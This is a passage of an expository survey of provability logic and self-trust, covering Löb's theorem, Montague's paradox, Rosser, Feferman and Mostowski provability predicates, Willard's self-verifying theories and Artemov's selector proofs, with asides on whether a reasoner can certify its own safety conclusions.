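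Ahrenbach gives up introspection completely, and adds a separate operator for knowledge. Write Kφ for "the reasoner knows φ". Both of the proposed logics have the following principles:

- Distribution for K and for B.
- Necessitation for K.
- The truth axiom, Kφ → φ.
- Knowledge entails belief, Kφ → Bφ.
- Pairwise consistency for B.

Necessitation for B follows, since whatever the reasoner knows it also believes.

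These principles alone do little to constrain how good the reasoner's grounds for a belief must be. Ahrenbach therefore adds a condition on belief and compares three candidates for it.

| Axiom | Statement | What it requires of a reasoner that believes φ |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident Belief | Bφ → BKφ | It believes that it knows φ. |
| Reasonable Belief | Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ | It does not believe that it fails to know φ. |
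| Supported Belief | Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ | It does not know that it fails to know φ. |

Ahrenbach rejects Overconfident Belief because a cautious agent should not think that all its beliefs amount to knowledge, and because the axiom would restore positive introspection and with it Löb's theorem. This is because knowledge entails belief, so BKφ implies BBφ. Each of the two logics instead adds either Reasonable Belief or Supported Belief. Reasonable Belief requires that, from the reasoner's own point of view, it might know what it believes. Supported Belief requires only that the reasoner's evidence leave this possible, and it follows from Reasonable Belief because knowledge entails belief.

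Even these conditions are demanding. Maria may believe that her lottery ticket will lose while knowing that she does not know it will, but both axioms rule this out.

Ahrenbach calls a logic "Löb-safe" if each operator lacks at least one ingredient of Löb's proof, or is not required to be consistent. The evidence consists of Kripke models in which positive introspection and Löb's axiom fail for B. In one, the reasoner considers only world v possible at both w and v, and p is false at v. At w it believes Bp → p but does not believe p, so Löb's axiom fails there.

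### Do the two logics survive self-reference?

Ahrenbach criticises S5 and KD45 for ignoring sentences that refer to themselves. The two new logics should meet the same standard but do not. We checked this with the derivations below, which are not in Ahrenbach's paper.

The knowledge operator has both the truth axiom and necessitation, which are all that Montague's argument requires. Let J be the sentence "I do not know this sentence". With J in place of G, the argument proves both ¬KJ and KJ. It doesn't use introspection, so removing introspection could not have prevented the contradiction.

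Dropping the truth axiom would not make either logic consistent. If the reasoner knew J, it would believe J, and by Supported Belief it would then not know ¬KJ. But J is equivalent to ¬KJ, so by congruence it would know ¬KJ. The reasoner can therefore prove ¬KJ without the truth axiom, and the contradiction follows as before. Reasonable Belief implies Supported Belief, so the same argument works with Reasonable Belief.

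Reasonable Belief also causes a problem for B directly. Not believing a sentence implies not knowing it, so a reasoner that believes ¬Bφ also believes ¬Kφ. Reasonable Belief therefore implies Bφ → ¬B¬Bφ, or equivalently B¬Bφ → ¬Bφ. This is trust in all of the reasoner's beliefs about what it does not believe, which G rules out for any reasoner with necessitation and congruence.

Ahrenbach's models could not have revealed these problems, because they satisfy the truth axiom and necessitation and so cannot contain a sentence like J. The same is true of the ordinary models of S5, so S5 would also look safe by this test.

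A reasoner that gives up introspection can keep distribution, necessitation and pairwise consistency for the belief operator alone. These are the principles of the modal logic KD, and Kurahashi's predicate shows that they are compatible with arithmetic.

The principles that the two logics share can also survive if knowledge is simply true belief. *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*, a paper on what happens to belief when knowledge is not introspective, uses this definition in one of its proofs, taking Kφ to mean Bφ ∧ φ. If B is Kurahashi's predicate, K has distribution, necessitation and the truth axiom, and knowledge entails belief. Arithmetic has no formula that is true of exactly the codes of true sentences, so the fixed-point lemma does not supply J, and Montague's argument does not apply. This is little help to Ahrenbach, who wants agents to be able to reason about sentences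 such as J. Reasonable Belief and Supported Belief still fail under this definition, because G alone refutes them.

### Can such a reasoner monitor itself?

The usual case for introspection is that beliefs are mental states, and believers have immediate access to their own mental states. Knowledge differs because it also depends on whether the belief is true. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that if knowledge requires a margin for error, the principle that people know what they know leads to paradox. One might hope that similar doubts also justify dropping introspection for belief.

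*Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* finds that the effect on belief depends on how knowledge and belief are connected. In one system, based on axioms by Robert Stalnaker, removing introspection for knowledge leaves KD45 as the logic of belief. In the other, believing φ means that for all the reasoner knows, it knows φ. Removing introspection for knowledge there also removes aggregation and both kinds of introspection for belief. But the reasoner still satisfies a weaker condition, ¬B(φ ∧ ¬Bφ), which means it never believes a Moore sentence such as "it is raining, and I do not believe that it is raining".

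A KD reasoner cannot prove, as a general law, that it never believes Moore sentences. G is equivalent to ¬BG, and therefore to G ∧ ¬BG, which is a Moore sentence. If the reasoner could prove the law, congruence would give it ¬BG, and therefore G. Necessitation would then give it BG, which contradicts ¬BG. This argument uses only necessitation and congruence, so keeping introspection or giving up aggregation would not avoid it.

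Giving up introspection matters in practice if a safety mechanism relies on it. Let U be "the plan is unsafe", and suppose the reasoner stops a plan when it believes that it believes U. To prove in advance that believing U will stop the plan, it needs BU → BBU, which KD does not guarantee. It could avoid needing this second layer of belief by stopping as soon as it believes U, for example with a program that reads its list of conclusions.

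That remedy does not cover everything. If B describes a search, then BG means that a certain computation succeeds, and the reasoner cannot prove that it would believe BG if BG were true. So it cannot count on itself to register the results of some computations, including its own search for a proof of G.

When such a reasoner examines itself, it finds a question about G that it cannot answer, but no proof of a defect that might make it want to replace its way of forming beliefs. It never proves that it fails to be introspective about G, because that would amount to proving ¬G. A KD reasoner that proved ¬G would also prove ¬BG, by necessitation and pairwise consistency, and hence G, which contradicts ¬G.

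The reasoner could add Bφ → BBφ as an axiom for every φ. If all its theorems are true, the addition is safe, because B still describes the old reasoner, which is in fact introspective. But the new reasoner has more beliefs and needs a new predicate to describe them. If that predicate also obeys KD, there is a new version of G, and the new reasoner cannot prove that it is introspective about that version.

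## Does a consistency proof about a specially built belief predicate count as trust?

A consistency proof about a specially built belief predicate counts as trust only if the reasoner forms its beliefs the way the predicate describes. Even then, the reasoner trusts the filter its conclusions pass through, and has no new reason to trust the theory that produces them.

If T is the same consistent theory in each case, the KD, MNP4 and ND4 reasoners have the same beliefs. They differ only in which closure rules T can prove for these beliefs under a given description. Suppose a club's oldest member happens to be its treasurer. The club's rules may guarantee that the treasurer can sign cheques without guaranteeing that the oldest member can.

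Visser (1989), in *Peano's Smart Children*, studied several of these predicates as reasoners with a built-in "self-correction procedure". In each case T can prove that, if T is consistent, the predicate applies to the same sentences as ordinary provability ("there is a proof of this sentence"). The two can therefore differ only if T is inconsistent, which T cannot rule out. Similarly, *Universal Rosser Predicates* (2017) notes that Rosser's predicate and the ordinary one differ only in models of arithmetic where Peano arithmetic counts as inconsistent. The consistency proofs all argue by cases: if T is consistent, so are the beliefs, and if T is inconsistent, the predicate's definition discards enough theorems to make the consistency statement true anyway.

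### Rosser's predicate

Rosser's definition uses a list of T's proofs ordered by code number, where each number codes a proof of at most one sentence. Bφ means that φ has a proof and no proof of ¬φ comes earlier in the list.

If T is consistent and proves φ, the proof has some number n, and none of the numbers up to n codes a proof of ¬φ. T can prove this by a finite calculation, so it proves Bφ, and necessitation holds. The Rosser rule follows in the same way. If T refutes φ by a proof with number n, it can prove that no proof of φ comes before n. Any later proof of φ doesn't count because the proof of ¬φ precedes it, so T proves ¬Bφ. Taking φ to be 0 = 1 gives weak consistency.

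Pairwise consistency looks even easier to prove if the predicate treats φ and ¬¬φ as the same sentence, since the first proof of φ and the first proof of ¬φ cannot each come before the other. Otherwise the argument has a gap, because a refutation of ¬φ is a proof of ¬¬φ, a different sentence from φ whose first proof may come much later.

If T is inconsistent, every sentence has a proof, and what the reasoner believes depends on the order of the list. Suppose φ comes before ¬φ, and φ → ψ before its negation, but ¬ψ before ψ. The reasoner then believes φ and φ → ψ but not ψ, so distribution fails. Introspection fails if φ comes before ¬φ but ¬Bφ comes before Bφ. T cannot rule out these failures unless the list has a suitable order. No order can guarantee both distribution and introspection, and Kurahashi notes that work by Guaspari and Solovay yields an order that guarantees neither.

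Arai (1990), in *Derivability Conditions on Rosser's Provability Predicates*, built the two predicates mentioned earlier, one with distribution and one with introspection, by reordering the list of theorems. Both orders follow the usual one until the listed sentences contradict each other.

To get distribution, Arai then assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, following the truth tables and making every sentence listed before the contradiction true. The rest of the list contains all sentences, with each sentence that is true under the assignment placed before its negation. Rosser's definition therefore picks out exactly the sentences that are true under the assignment, which are closed under modus ponens.

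To satisfy introspection, the construction goes through all sentences in order of code number and adds Bφ to the list at the same step as φ. It reaches ¬Bφ only later, because ¬Bφ has a larger code number than φ, so a reasoner that believes φ also believes Bφ. If ¬Bφ was already on the list before the contradiction appeared, the construction adds ¬φ before φ, so the reasoner does not believe φ.

T can prove that both lists contain the same sentences as the ordinary list. The lists differ only in order, but that order determines which closure rule T can prove.

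### Feferman's predicate

Solomon Feferman's predicate filters axioms instead of conclusions. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are listed in a fixed order, and a proof counts if the axioms up to and including the last one it uses are consistent. The review of *A smart child of Peano's* describes a similar predicate, where Bφ means that for some n the theory IΣₙ is consistent and proves φ. IΣₙ is Peano arithmetic with induction restricted to formulas up to the nth level of complexity.

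B is still a provability predicate because Peano arithmetic can prove the consistency of each finite part of itself. If it proves φ from its first n axioms, it can also prove that those n axioms are consistent, and so it proves Bφ. It cannot prove the single statement that all its finite parts are consistent, since that would be proving its own consistency.

Suppose there were accepted proofs of both φ and ¬φ. The check on the proof that uses the later axiom also covers every axiom in the other proof. But a consistent set of axioms cannot prove both φ and ¬φ, so the two proofs cannot both be accepted. Distribution follows by the same reasoning, because accepted proofs of φ and φ → ψ can be joined into an accepted proof of ψ. Kurahashi records that the reasoner can prove distribution as a single statement about all sentences, and can prove that its beliefs include every theorem of pure logic.

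Introspection is the rule that fails. Suppose Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, but its first n axioms are consistent for some large n, and adding the next axiom makes them inconsistent. The reasoner then believes exactly what follows from those n axioms, including their conjunction φ. If it also believed Bφ, the n axioms would prove that some consistent set of axioms implies φ, and hence that they are themselves consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

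Feferman's predicate does not describe a search, because confirming that a set of axioms is consistent means ruling out infinitely many possible proofs of a contradiction. A predicate that did describe a search could not provably obey as many closure rules and still have a consistency proof.

### Mostowski's predicate

Mostowski's predicate B is ordinary provability with only the sentence 0 = 1 left out. T can therefore prove ¬B(0 = 1), but it can't prove ¬B(0 = 2), because that would amount to proving that T is consistent in the ordinary sense.

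Congruence therefore fails, because T proves that 0 = 1 and 0 = 2 are equivalent. Monotonicity and distribution fail for the same reason.

The predicate satisfies some stronger conditions besides aggregation and introspection. Kurahashi shows that T can prove that the beliefs the predicate describes include all theorems of pure logic and all true statements of the form "this search succeeds". A consistency proof can therefore be worthless even when the predicate satisfies many reasonable conditions.

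### Is the proof too cheap?

An obvious objection is that the consistency was written into the description. *Second incompleteness theorem* calls Feferman's predicate "interesting, though strange" and asks why anyone should prefer one formal version of consistency to another. In *My route to arithmetization*, Feferman recalls that Georg Kreisel kept belittling "non-natural" consistency statements and asking for an account of the canonical way to present a theory. Feferman eventually granted that Kreisel was partly right and, in the 1980s, worked out an account based on how people present formal systems in practice.

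The objection is strongest against the version of Rosser's predicate that treats φ and ¬¬φ as the same sentence. The proof of pairwise consistency uses only the fact that one of two entries in a list comes first. The same proof would work for an alphabetical list of all sentences, so it is no evidence about T. Similarly, Maria could say that her considered opinions never clash if she counts an opinion as "considered" only when it contradicts none of her earlier ones. She might still hold and act on many opinions that do clash.

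Feferman's trick has a limit that he overlooked in 1960. Suppose some finite part S of Peano arithmetic can confirm, for each axiom of T and for nothing else, that it fits a given description. Then T cannot prove its own consistency under that description. To see why, replace the description with a new one, "S proves that the sentence fits the old description". The new description only requires a search for a proof in S, so the usual incompleteness theorem applies to it. Peano arithmetic can prove that S proves only truths, so whatever fits the new description also fits the old one, and a consistency proof for the old description would carry over to the new one. Feferman's own description avoids this result because no single finite part of Peano arithmetic can prove all the consistency facts needed to confirm that later and later axioms fit it.

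The natural reply to the objection that the consistency proof is too easy is that a reasoner could run the check. Before accepting φ, it would search the finitely many earlier entries for a proof of ¬φ, and it would never act on a sentence that failed the test. The predicate would then describe the reasoner's beliefs accurately, and the theorem would be about its behaviour. The ease of the proof would be no more of a problem than the ease of proving that a database contains no duplicates when the program rejects every duplicate entry.

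Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna devised a more thorough check, which Visser describes. The reasoner keeps a list of accepted sentences and adds a new theorem only if the list stays consistent by the truth tables. A computer can carry out this test at every step, so the reasoner could be run. It is a KD reasoner because T can prove both pairwise consistency and distribution for the accepted sentences.

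The reply is less convincing for Feferman's predicate. Visser describes a procedure that lists proofs and checks for contradictions. When it finds one, it identifies the last axiom used in the contradictory proof and strikes out every proof that uses that axiom or a later one. The beliefs are the conclusions of proofs that are never struck out. The reasoner can run this procedure, but it has to act on conclusions that it may later withdraw. A reasoner can easily run Mostowski's check, but it gains almost nothing from it.

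### What the reasoners believe if T is inconsistent

If T is consistent, none of these checks ever rejects a theorem, so the value of a check depends on what it does when T is inconsistent. Some mathematicians have taken the possibility of inconsistency seriously even for Peano arithmetic. Chow, in *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, reports that the Fields medalist Vladimir Voevodsky said in a 2010 lecture that he seriously suspected someone might find an inconsistency. About a year later, Edward Nelson of Princeton announced a proof that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, but he soon withdrew it.

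The table also includes Kreisel's variant of Rosser's predicate, which stops accepting proofs once the list contains both a sentence and its negation.

| Predicate | What the reasoner believes if T is inconsistent | The check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary provability | Every sentence | None |
| Mostowski | Every sentence except 0 = 1 | Compare the conclusion with one sentence |
| Rosser, with φ and ¬¬φ treated alike | Whichever of φ and ¬φ has the earlier proof | Look back for a proof of the negation |
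| Kreisel's variant | Only finitely many sentences | Look back for any contradictory pair |
| Bernardi and Montagna | One of φ and ¬φ for every φ, in agreement with the truth tables | Test the whole list by truth tables |
| Feferman | The consequences of the longest consistent run of axioms | No finite check is enough |

Mostowski's reasoner would believe that every plan is safe and also that every plan is unsafe. Its proof that it does not believe 0 = 1 would still be correct, but useless.

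Rosser's reasoner would reach only one verdict on each plan, but the verdict would depend on the order of the proofs. According to *Universal Rosser Predicates*, there is a single Rosser predicate that can pick out any consistent and complete extension of Peano arithmetic, in a suitable model where Peano arithmetic counts as inconsistent. So T cannot rule out that the filter would settle open questions in any one of these ways. Kreisel's variant is more cautious, because the reasoner forms no new beliefs after the first contradiction.

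The Bernardi–Montagna reasoner seems to do better, since its beliefs are closed under modus ponens and pass every truth-table test. But these tests treat a general sentence as a single unit, so they do not detect the contradiction between "every plan that passed the audit is safe" and "plan 5 passed the audit and is not safe". Visser shows that T can prove that the reasoner's beliefs, taken as axioms, imply exactly the theorems of T. If T is inconsistent, the beliefs therefore lead to a contradiction by ordinary logic, despite passing the truth-table tests. T also cannot prove that no contradiction follows from them, because this would amount to proving its own consistency.

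Feferman's reasoner would keep the most sensible beliefs, a consistent set closed under full logic, but it could never be sure that a conclusion belonged to this set.

A reasoner that runs Rosser's check or the Bernardi–Montagna check is therefore guaranteed never to accept both a sentence and its negation. This guarantee does not depend on trusting T, since the argument is elementary and holds for any list of sentences. But it gives no reason to think that the accepted sentence of each pair is the true one. The reasoner can prove the reflection instance Bφ → φ for the sentences it has refuted, but the check does not help it do so for the undecided sentences on which its future plans may depend.

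### Beliefs that really lack closure

If T is consistent, all these reasoners have beliefs that are closed under logic, but some other reasoners do not. Suppose a reasoner believes a sentence only if T has a proof of it with at most a million symbols. It may believe φ and φ → ψ but not ψ, because every proof of ψ is too long. Belief defined as high probability is not closed under logic either. The million-symbol reasoner's consistency can be proved without a special definition of belief. There are only finitely many proofs of at most a million symbols, so if T is consistent, checking each one gives a proof in T that none ends in 0 = 1. But necessitation fails, because the reasoner does not believe all of T's theorems.

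Dan Willard's self-verifying theories appear to be another example, because some of them do not use the cut rule. This rule lets a proof use lemmas, so that someone who has proved φ and φ → ψ can conclude ψ. Semantic tableaux are a method of proof without it. To prove ψ, one assumes ¬ψ and breaks it and the axioms down into simpler sentences, branching wherever there are alternatives, until every branch contains a sentence and its negation.

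Anything provable with lemmas also has a tableau proof, so the theorems are closed under modus ponens. But the tableau proof can be enormously longer, so a reasoner with limited time may never find it, and a theory that proves little about large numbers may be unable to prove that such a proof exists.

### What Willard's theories prove about themselves

Willard (2001), in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, starts from a theory A, such as Peano arithmetic, and builds a weaker theory IS(A). Its basic operations are subtraction, division and five others whose results are never larger than their largest input. IS(A) has four groups of axioms:

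- names for all the numbers, with axioms that define them;
- basic facts about the operations, and the statement that any two numbers have a sum;
- for each statement φ that some checkable property holds of all numbers, the axiom "if A proves φ, then φ";
- the statement that there is no tableau proof of 0 = 1 from all these axioms, including this one.

The third group lets IS(A) prove every theorem of A that has this universal form. IS(A) cannot prove that any two numbers have a product, but it can express multiplication through the relation "z is the product of x and y". *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013) explains that laws such as associativity can be stated as universal facts about this relation. IS(A) can therefore prove how products behave where they exist.

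The objection that the consistency proof is too easy can be raised here too, because the theory's consistency is simply one of its axioms. Willard replies that anyone can add such an axiom to any theory, but the result is usually inconsistent, as it is for Peano arithmetic. IS(A) is consistent whenever A is, so it passes the earlier test for safe self-trust. Unlike the Rosser-style statements, its consistency axiom would also be false if the theory were inconsistent, because it covers every tableau proof without filtering any out.

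Willard has two further theories that prove more about themselves:

| Theory | Arithmetic it gives up | Proof method | What it proves about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS(A) | Any two numbers have a product | Tableaux | It has no proof of 0 = 1. |
| ISλ(A) | The same | Tableaux | The same, and if it proves that all numbers have some property, then all numbers up to x have it, provided x is smaller than a fixed root (such as the square root) of some number. |
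| ISREF(A) | Also that any two numbers have a sum, and that every number has a successor | Ordinary proofs, with the cut rule | The same, but x only has to be at least two less than some number. |

The consistency proof for ISREF(A) shows why giving up arithmetic helps. Each of the theory's axioms about itself has the form "if φ has a proof that mentions no number above i, then φ is true in the miniature world whose only numbers are 0 to i". Suppose A is consistent but one of these axioms is false, and take the smallest i for which this happens. Some φ then has such a proof but is false in the world of 0 to i, so the proof must use an axiom that is false there. That axiom must be another one about the theory's own proofs, because the arithmetical axioms are true universal statements whose operations never lead out of the miniature world. But if it is false in this world, it is false for some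 number smaller than i, which contradicts the choice of i. The argument would fail if the theory contained the axiom "every number has a successor", which is false in every miniature world.

ISREF(A) uses modus ponens in its proofs but has trouble proving that its beliefs are closed under modus ponens. The obvious way to prove this closure is to join a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ. The joined proof has a larger code number, and ISREF(A) cannot prove in general that this number exists.

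Willard admits that these theories are "clearly awkward in some serious respects". He offers them as a partial answer to the question of how people can have any confidence in their own reasoning, given Gödel's theorem.

### The limits on extending them

These theories can recover little of what they give up. Pavel Pudlák proved that no consistent theory in which sums and products always exist can prove its own consistency for proofs with the cut rule. Robert Solovay showed that the same limit holds for a theory in which only successors are guaranteed to exist, if it also proves the universal facts about subtraction and division that Peano arithmetic proves. So ISREF(A) cannot recover even the axiom that every number has a successor.

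IS(A) also cannot prove that everything provable with lemmas (the cut rule) has a tableau proof. If it could, it could use its tableau consistency to prove that it is also consistent with the cut rule, which Solovay's theorem rules out. IS(A) therefore has the same gap between actual and provable closure as the specially built predicates, although its belief predicate is an ordinary description of its proofs.

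Later results further limited which theories of this kind can prove their own consistency. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) reports that two tableau-based theories lose this ability if they assume that any two whole numbers have a product. They keep it if they assume only a version of a computer's floating-point multiplication, which works with rounded numbers. According to *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems*, a theory that assumes only addition cannot prove its own consistency if its tableaux may use lemmas with just two layers of quantifiers, such as "for every x there is a y".

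Giving up the assumption that numbers have successors is not enough to allow full reflection. Willard proves that no consistent theory with the same universal facts about subtraction and division can prove Bφ → φ for every universal statement φ, with or without that assumption. ISREF(A) comes very close to this limit. It can prove that if y codes a proof that all numbers have some property, then all numbers up to y − 1 have it. Willard's theorem implies that essentially no consistent theory can prove the same for all numbers up to y.

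## Can a reasoner at least trust its beliefs about checkable facts and safety claims?

A reasoner can trust all its beliefs about facts that a finite calculation can check, but it must then give up a natural rule for applying general beliefs to particular cases. Many safety claims have the form "this never happens". A reasoner that forms its beliefs by searching for proofs cannot trust all its beliefs of this form, whichever closure rules it keeps besides necessitation.

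In a bounded statement, every quantifier has an upper limit. For example, "none of the first thousand steps of this program deletes the log" is bounded, and a computer can settle it by running those steps. A "never" statement puts an unlimited "for every" in front of a bounded statement, as in "no step of this program ever deletes the log". Finding one step that deletes the log would refute this claim, but it can't be proved just by checking steps one at a time.

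Unless stated otherwise, the reasoners below obey necessitation, and B describes a search, as it does for ordinary provability and Rosser's predicate.

### "Never" statements

Montague's argument uses reflection for only one sentence, G, which means "I do not believe this sentence". If believing a sentence means that a search finds a proof of it, then G is a "never" statement, because it means that no step of the search finds a proof of G.

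Without congruence, the reasoner might treat G differently from the same claim rewritten as "for every x, …". Kurahashi avoids this problem with a sentence that means "I do not believe the standard form of this sentence", where the standard form has all its quantifiers at the front. That standard form, N, is ∀x δ(x) with δ bounded, and the reasoner proves N ↔ ¬BN. Montague's argument then applies to N as it does to G, so the reasoner cannot prove BN → N.

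This argument does not apply to Feferman's predicate, which does not describe a search. Feferman's reasoner believes whatever follows from some consistent initial run of its axioms. Suppose the list of axioms begins with those for addition and multiplication, and the reasoner believes a false "never" statement. A finite calculation from those first axioms then confirms a counterexample, so the run of axioms behind the belief would contradict itself. Peano arithmetic can prove this, so Feferman's reasoner trusts all its "never" beliefs, although it may have to act on conclusions that it later withdraws.

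### Checkable facts

A reasoner with the Rosser rule can trust its belief in any sentence that it can prove or refute. This includes every bounded sentence, because the reasoner can settle each one by calculation.

This kind of trust saves no work. To prove "if I believe that step 5,000 is safe, then it is safe" in this way, the reasoner has to check step 5,000 itself. A planner that wants to rely on its later conclusions needs one statement that covers every step:

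∀x (Bδ(x) → δ(x)).

Here δ(x) could be "step x does not delete the log". Bδ(x) means that the reasoner believes the sentence formed by putting the numeral for x into δ. A reasoner has general trust in checkable facts if it can prove this statement for every bounded δ.

A reasoner can get general trust by checking before believing. Kurahashi constructs a predicate under which the reasoner believes a statement of the form "this search succeeds" exactly when it is true. Bounded statements are a special case. A reasoner could follow this policy by running each search and accepting the statement only once the search succeeds. It could then trust every belief that something happens at some point, but still not every belief that something never happens. This predicate violates congruence.

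General trust also follows from pairwise consistency and bounded completeness together. Pairwise consistency must be a single sentence, "for every φ, I do not believe both φ and ¬φ". Bounded completeness says that the reasoner believes every true checkable fact, or ∀x (δ(x) → Bδ(x)) for every bounded δ. If the reasoner believed δ(x) when it was false, ¬δ(x) would be a true bounded statement, so the reasoner would believe that too, which pairwise consistency rules out. Proving pairwise consistency separately for each φ would not be enough, because the argument has to cover all values of x at once.

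A reasoner can combine necessitation, distribution and general trust in checkable facts, because Kurahashi lists a predicate with all three properties.

Such a reasoner can even trust its "never" beliefs up to a deadline. If it believes that no step ever deletes the log, then by monotonicity it believes that none of the first million steps does. The statement about the first million steps is bounded, so by general trust it is true. The reasoner can prove all this without running the program, and the same argument works for any deadline it names in advance.

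### Applying general beliefs to particular cases

The rule that conflicts with general trust is instantiation:

B(∀x φ(x)) → ∀x Bφ(x).

If Maria believes that every plan that passed the audit is safe, then she believes of each plan that it is safe if it passed. Logicians call this the converse Barcan formula. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used a version of it in the first detailed proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

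Kurahashi proves that a consistent reasoner with instantiation cannot have general trust in checkable facts. The proof uses N, which is ∀x δ(x) for a bounded δ:

1. BN → ∀x Bδ(x), by instantiation.
2. ∀x (Bδ(x) → δ(x)), by general trust.
3. BN → ∀x δ(x), from lines 1 and 2.
4. BN → N, because N is ∀x δ(x).

Line 4 is reflection for N, which leads to a contradiction. By instantiation, a reasoner that believes something never happens also believes, for each case, that it doesn't happen in that case. By general trust, each of those beliefs is true. Instantiation and general trust together would therefore make the reasoner trust all its "never" beliefs.

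Uniform monotonicity has the same effect, because it implies instantiation. Under uniform monotonicity, if the reasoner proves that φ(x) implies ψ(x) for every x, it also proves that Bφ(x) implies Bψ(x) for every x. Since ∀x φ(x) implies φ(y) for every y, the rule gives B(∀x φ(x)) → Bφ(y) for every y, which is instantiation. Ordinary monotonicity gives this implication only for one number at a time, which is enough for the argument about deadlines but not for line 1 above.

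Instantiation and congruence together also imply ordinary monotonicity. Suppose the reasoner proves φ → ψ and believes φ. Let χ(y) mean "if y = 0, then ψ, and if y ≠ 0, then ψ → φ". Then χ(0) is equivalent to ψ, and ∀y χ(y) is equivalent to ψ ∧ (ψ → φ), and hence to φ. The reasoner therefore believes ∀y χ(y) by congruence, χ(0) by instantiation, and ψ by congruence again.

Hilbert and Bernays showed that a reasoner with monotonicity, instantiation and bounded completeness cannot prove pairwise consistency as a single sentence. Kurahashi's result makes the monotonicity assumption unnecessary. With bounded completeness, pairwise consistency would give general trust, which instantiation rules out.

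### Proving each case without the general statement

A reasoner with instantiation can prove every individual case of general trust without being able to prove general trust itself. Kurahashi lists a predicate with distribution, instantiation and bounded completeness for which the reasoner proves pairwise consistency for each sentence. The Rosser rule follows, so the reasoner proves Bδ(0) → δ(0), Bδ(1) → δ(1) and so on for every bounded δ. But for some δ it cannot prove ∀x (Bδ(x) → δ(x)).

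*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) uses nonstandard models to explain a gap of the same kind. These models satisfy the axioms of arithmetic but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2, ...). If T is consistent, it has a model in which one of the extra numbers satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", although no ordinary number does. T therefore cannot prove that no number codes such a proof, although it can prove this for each ordinary number.

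### Artemov's case-by-case consistency

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that this gap lets a theory prove its own consistency after all. Hilbert wanted consistency proofs about finite derivations, which have ordinary numbers as codes. Artemov considers the sentence "for every x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1" too strong because it also covers the extra numbers. He instead represents consistency as an infinite series of statements: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on.

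If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can prove each of these by calculation. Artemov asks for something more systematic, a selector proof, as set out in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024). It consists of a computable function s and a proof in Peano arithmetic that, for every x, s(x) codes a proof of the statement about x. Given a derivation d, Artemov's function builds a proof that d does not end in 0 = 1:

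1. Find an upper limit on the complexity of the formulas in d.
2. Write down a definition of truth for formulas up to that complexity.
3. Prove that the axioms in d are true by this definition, and that the rules of inference preserve truth.
4. Conclude that every line of d is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it is not one of those lines.

Arithmetic can define truth for formulas up to any given level of complexity but not for all formulas at once, so the proofs for different derivations need different definitions of truth. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) shows that in Peano arithmetic, case-by-case proofs yield the general statement exactly when some finite set of axioms is enough for all the cases. The case-by-case proofs of consistency don't meet this condition, because they need more induction axioms as the derivations become more complex.

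Let B now be ordinary provability in Peano arithmetic, and let δ(x) be "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". Artemov's selector proof establishes ∀x Bδ(x), "for every x, I believe that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". To infer ∀x δ(x), which states its own consistency, the reasoner would need ∀x (Bδ(x) → δ(x)), an instance of general trust in checkable facts. It cannot prove this instance, because it could then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

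The philosopher Riki Heck objected in 2019 that even inconsistent theories pass a test of this kind. A weak fragment of arithmetic proves ∀x Bδ(x) for any theory that includes basic arithmetic, even for Peano arithmetic with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. If the theory is consistent, it can confirm each case by calculation, and if it is inconsistent, it proves everything. Artemov replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), a post to the same mailing list, that Heck had misunderstood the proposal and that he had rejected this notion of consistency in the original paper. Heck answered that Artemov's own proof was just an informal version of the same thing.

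Gadsby's results support Heck on the formal point. For a checkable property F, a theory T has a selector proof of F exactly when it can prove "if T is consistent, then F(x) for every x". If F(x) is "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T", this becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which any theory can prove. So the existence of a selector proof of T's consistency is no evidence that T is consistent. Selector proofs of consistency for stronger theories are more informative, since they show that if T is consistent, the stronger theory is too. But T has no such proof for the theory formed by adding "T is consistent" to its axioms.

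Artemov agrees that some selectors are worthless. One checks whether x codes a proof of 0 = 1 and, if so, uses the contradiction to prove that x doesn't. Artemov therefore also requires an informal mathematical proof that explains why no derivation can end in 0 = 1. He points out that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem needs informal judgment too, because someone has to decide that the standard consistency sentence expresses consistency and Rosser's does not.

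This is a fair reply to the charge of triviality, but it does not give the reasoner more self-trust. The informal proof relies on induction axioms of every level of complexity, so it will convince only someone who already accepts all of them. The formal part shows only that certain proofs exist. Grobner, who extends selector proofs to set theory, notes that they give no general way to infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable.

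The missing step matters when Artemov applies the result to "never" statements. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves ∀x F(x), where F is checkable. If F(n) were false for some n, Peano arithmetic would also prove ¬F(n), and some number k would code a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov says that the selector proof rules this out, but the selector supplies only a proof in Peano arithmetic that k does not code such a proof. If k did code one, Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent, so it would still prove that k does not code one.

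Artemov concludes that no logical barrier prevents AI systems from verifying their own derivations. This is correct for a single derivation, but then the system could just check whether the last line is 0 = 1. A system that has to approve its future conclusions in advance still needs to trust its derivations in general.

### Which beliefs a reasoner can trust

The table shows which rules can accompany each kind of trust. All the reasoners obey necessitation.

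| What the reasoner trusts | Rules it can also have | Rules it cannot also have |
|---|---|---|
| Each bounded sentence separately | Distribution and instantiation, or monotonicity, introspection and instantiation | Congruence, aggregation and introspection together |
| All bounded statements, in general form | Distribution and bounded completeness | Instantiation, and so uniform monotonicity |
| All "never" statements, if B describes a search | None, because necessitation already rules this out | |
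| All "never" statements, with Feferman's predicate | Distribution and instantiation | Introspection |

A reasoner that searches for proofs mainly has to choose between general trust in checkable facts and instantiation. General trust lets it rely on later conclusions about particular steps without repeating the calculations. With instantiation, it knows in advance that if it believes a general claim, it will also believe that claim for every case.

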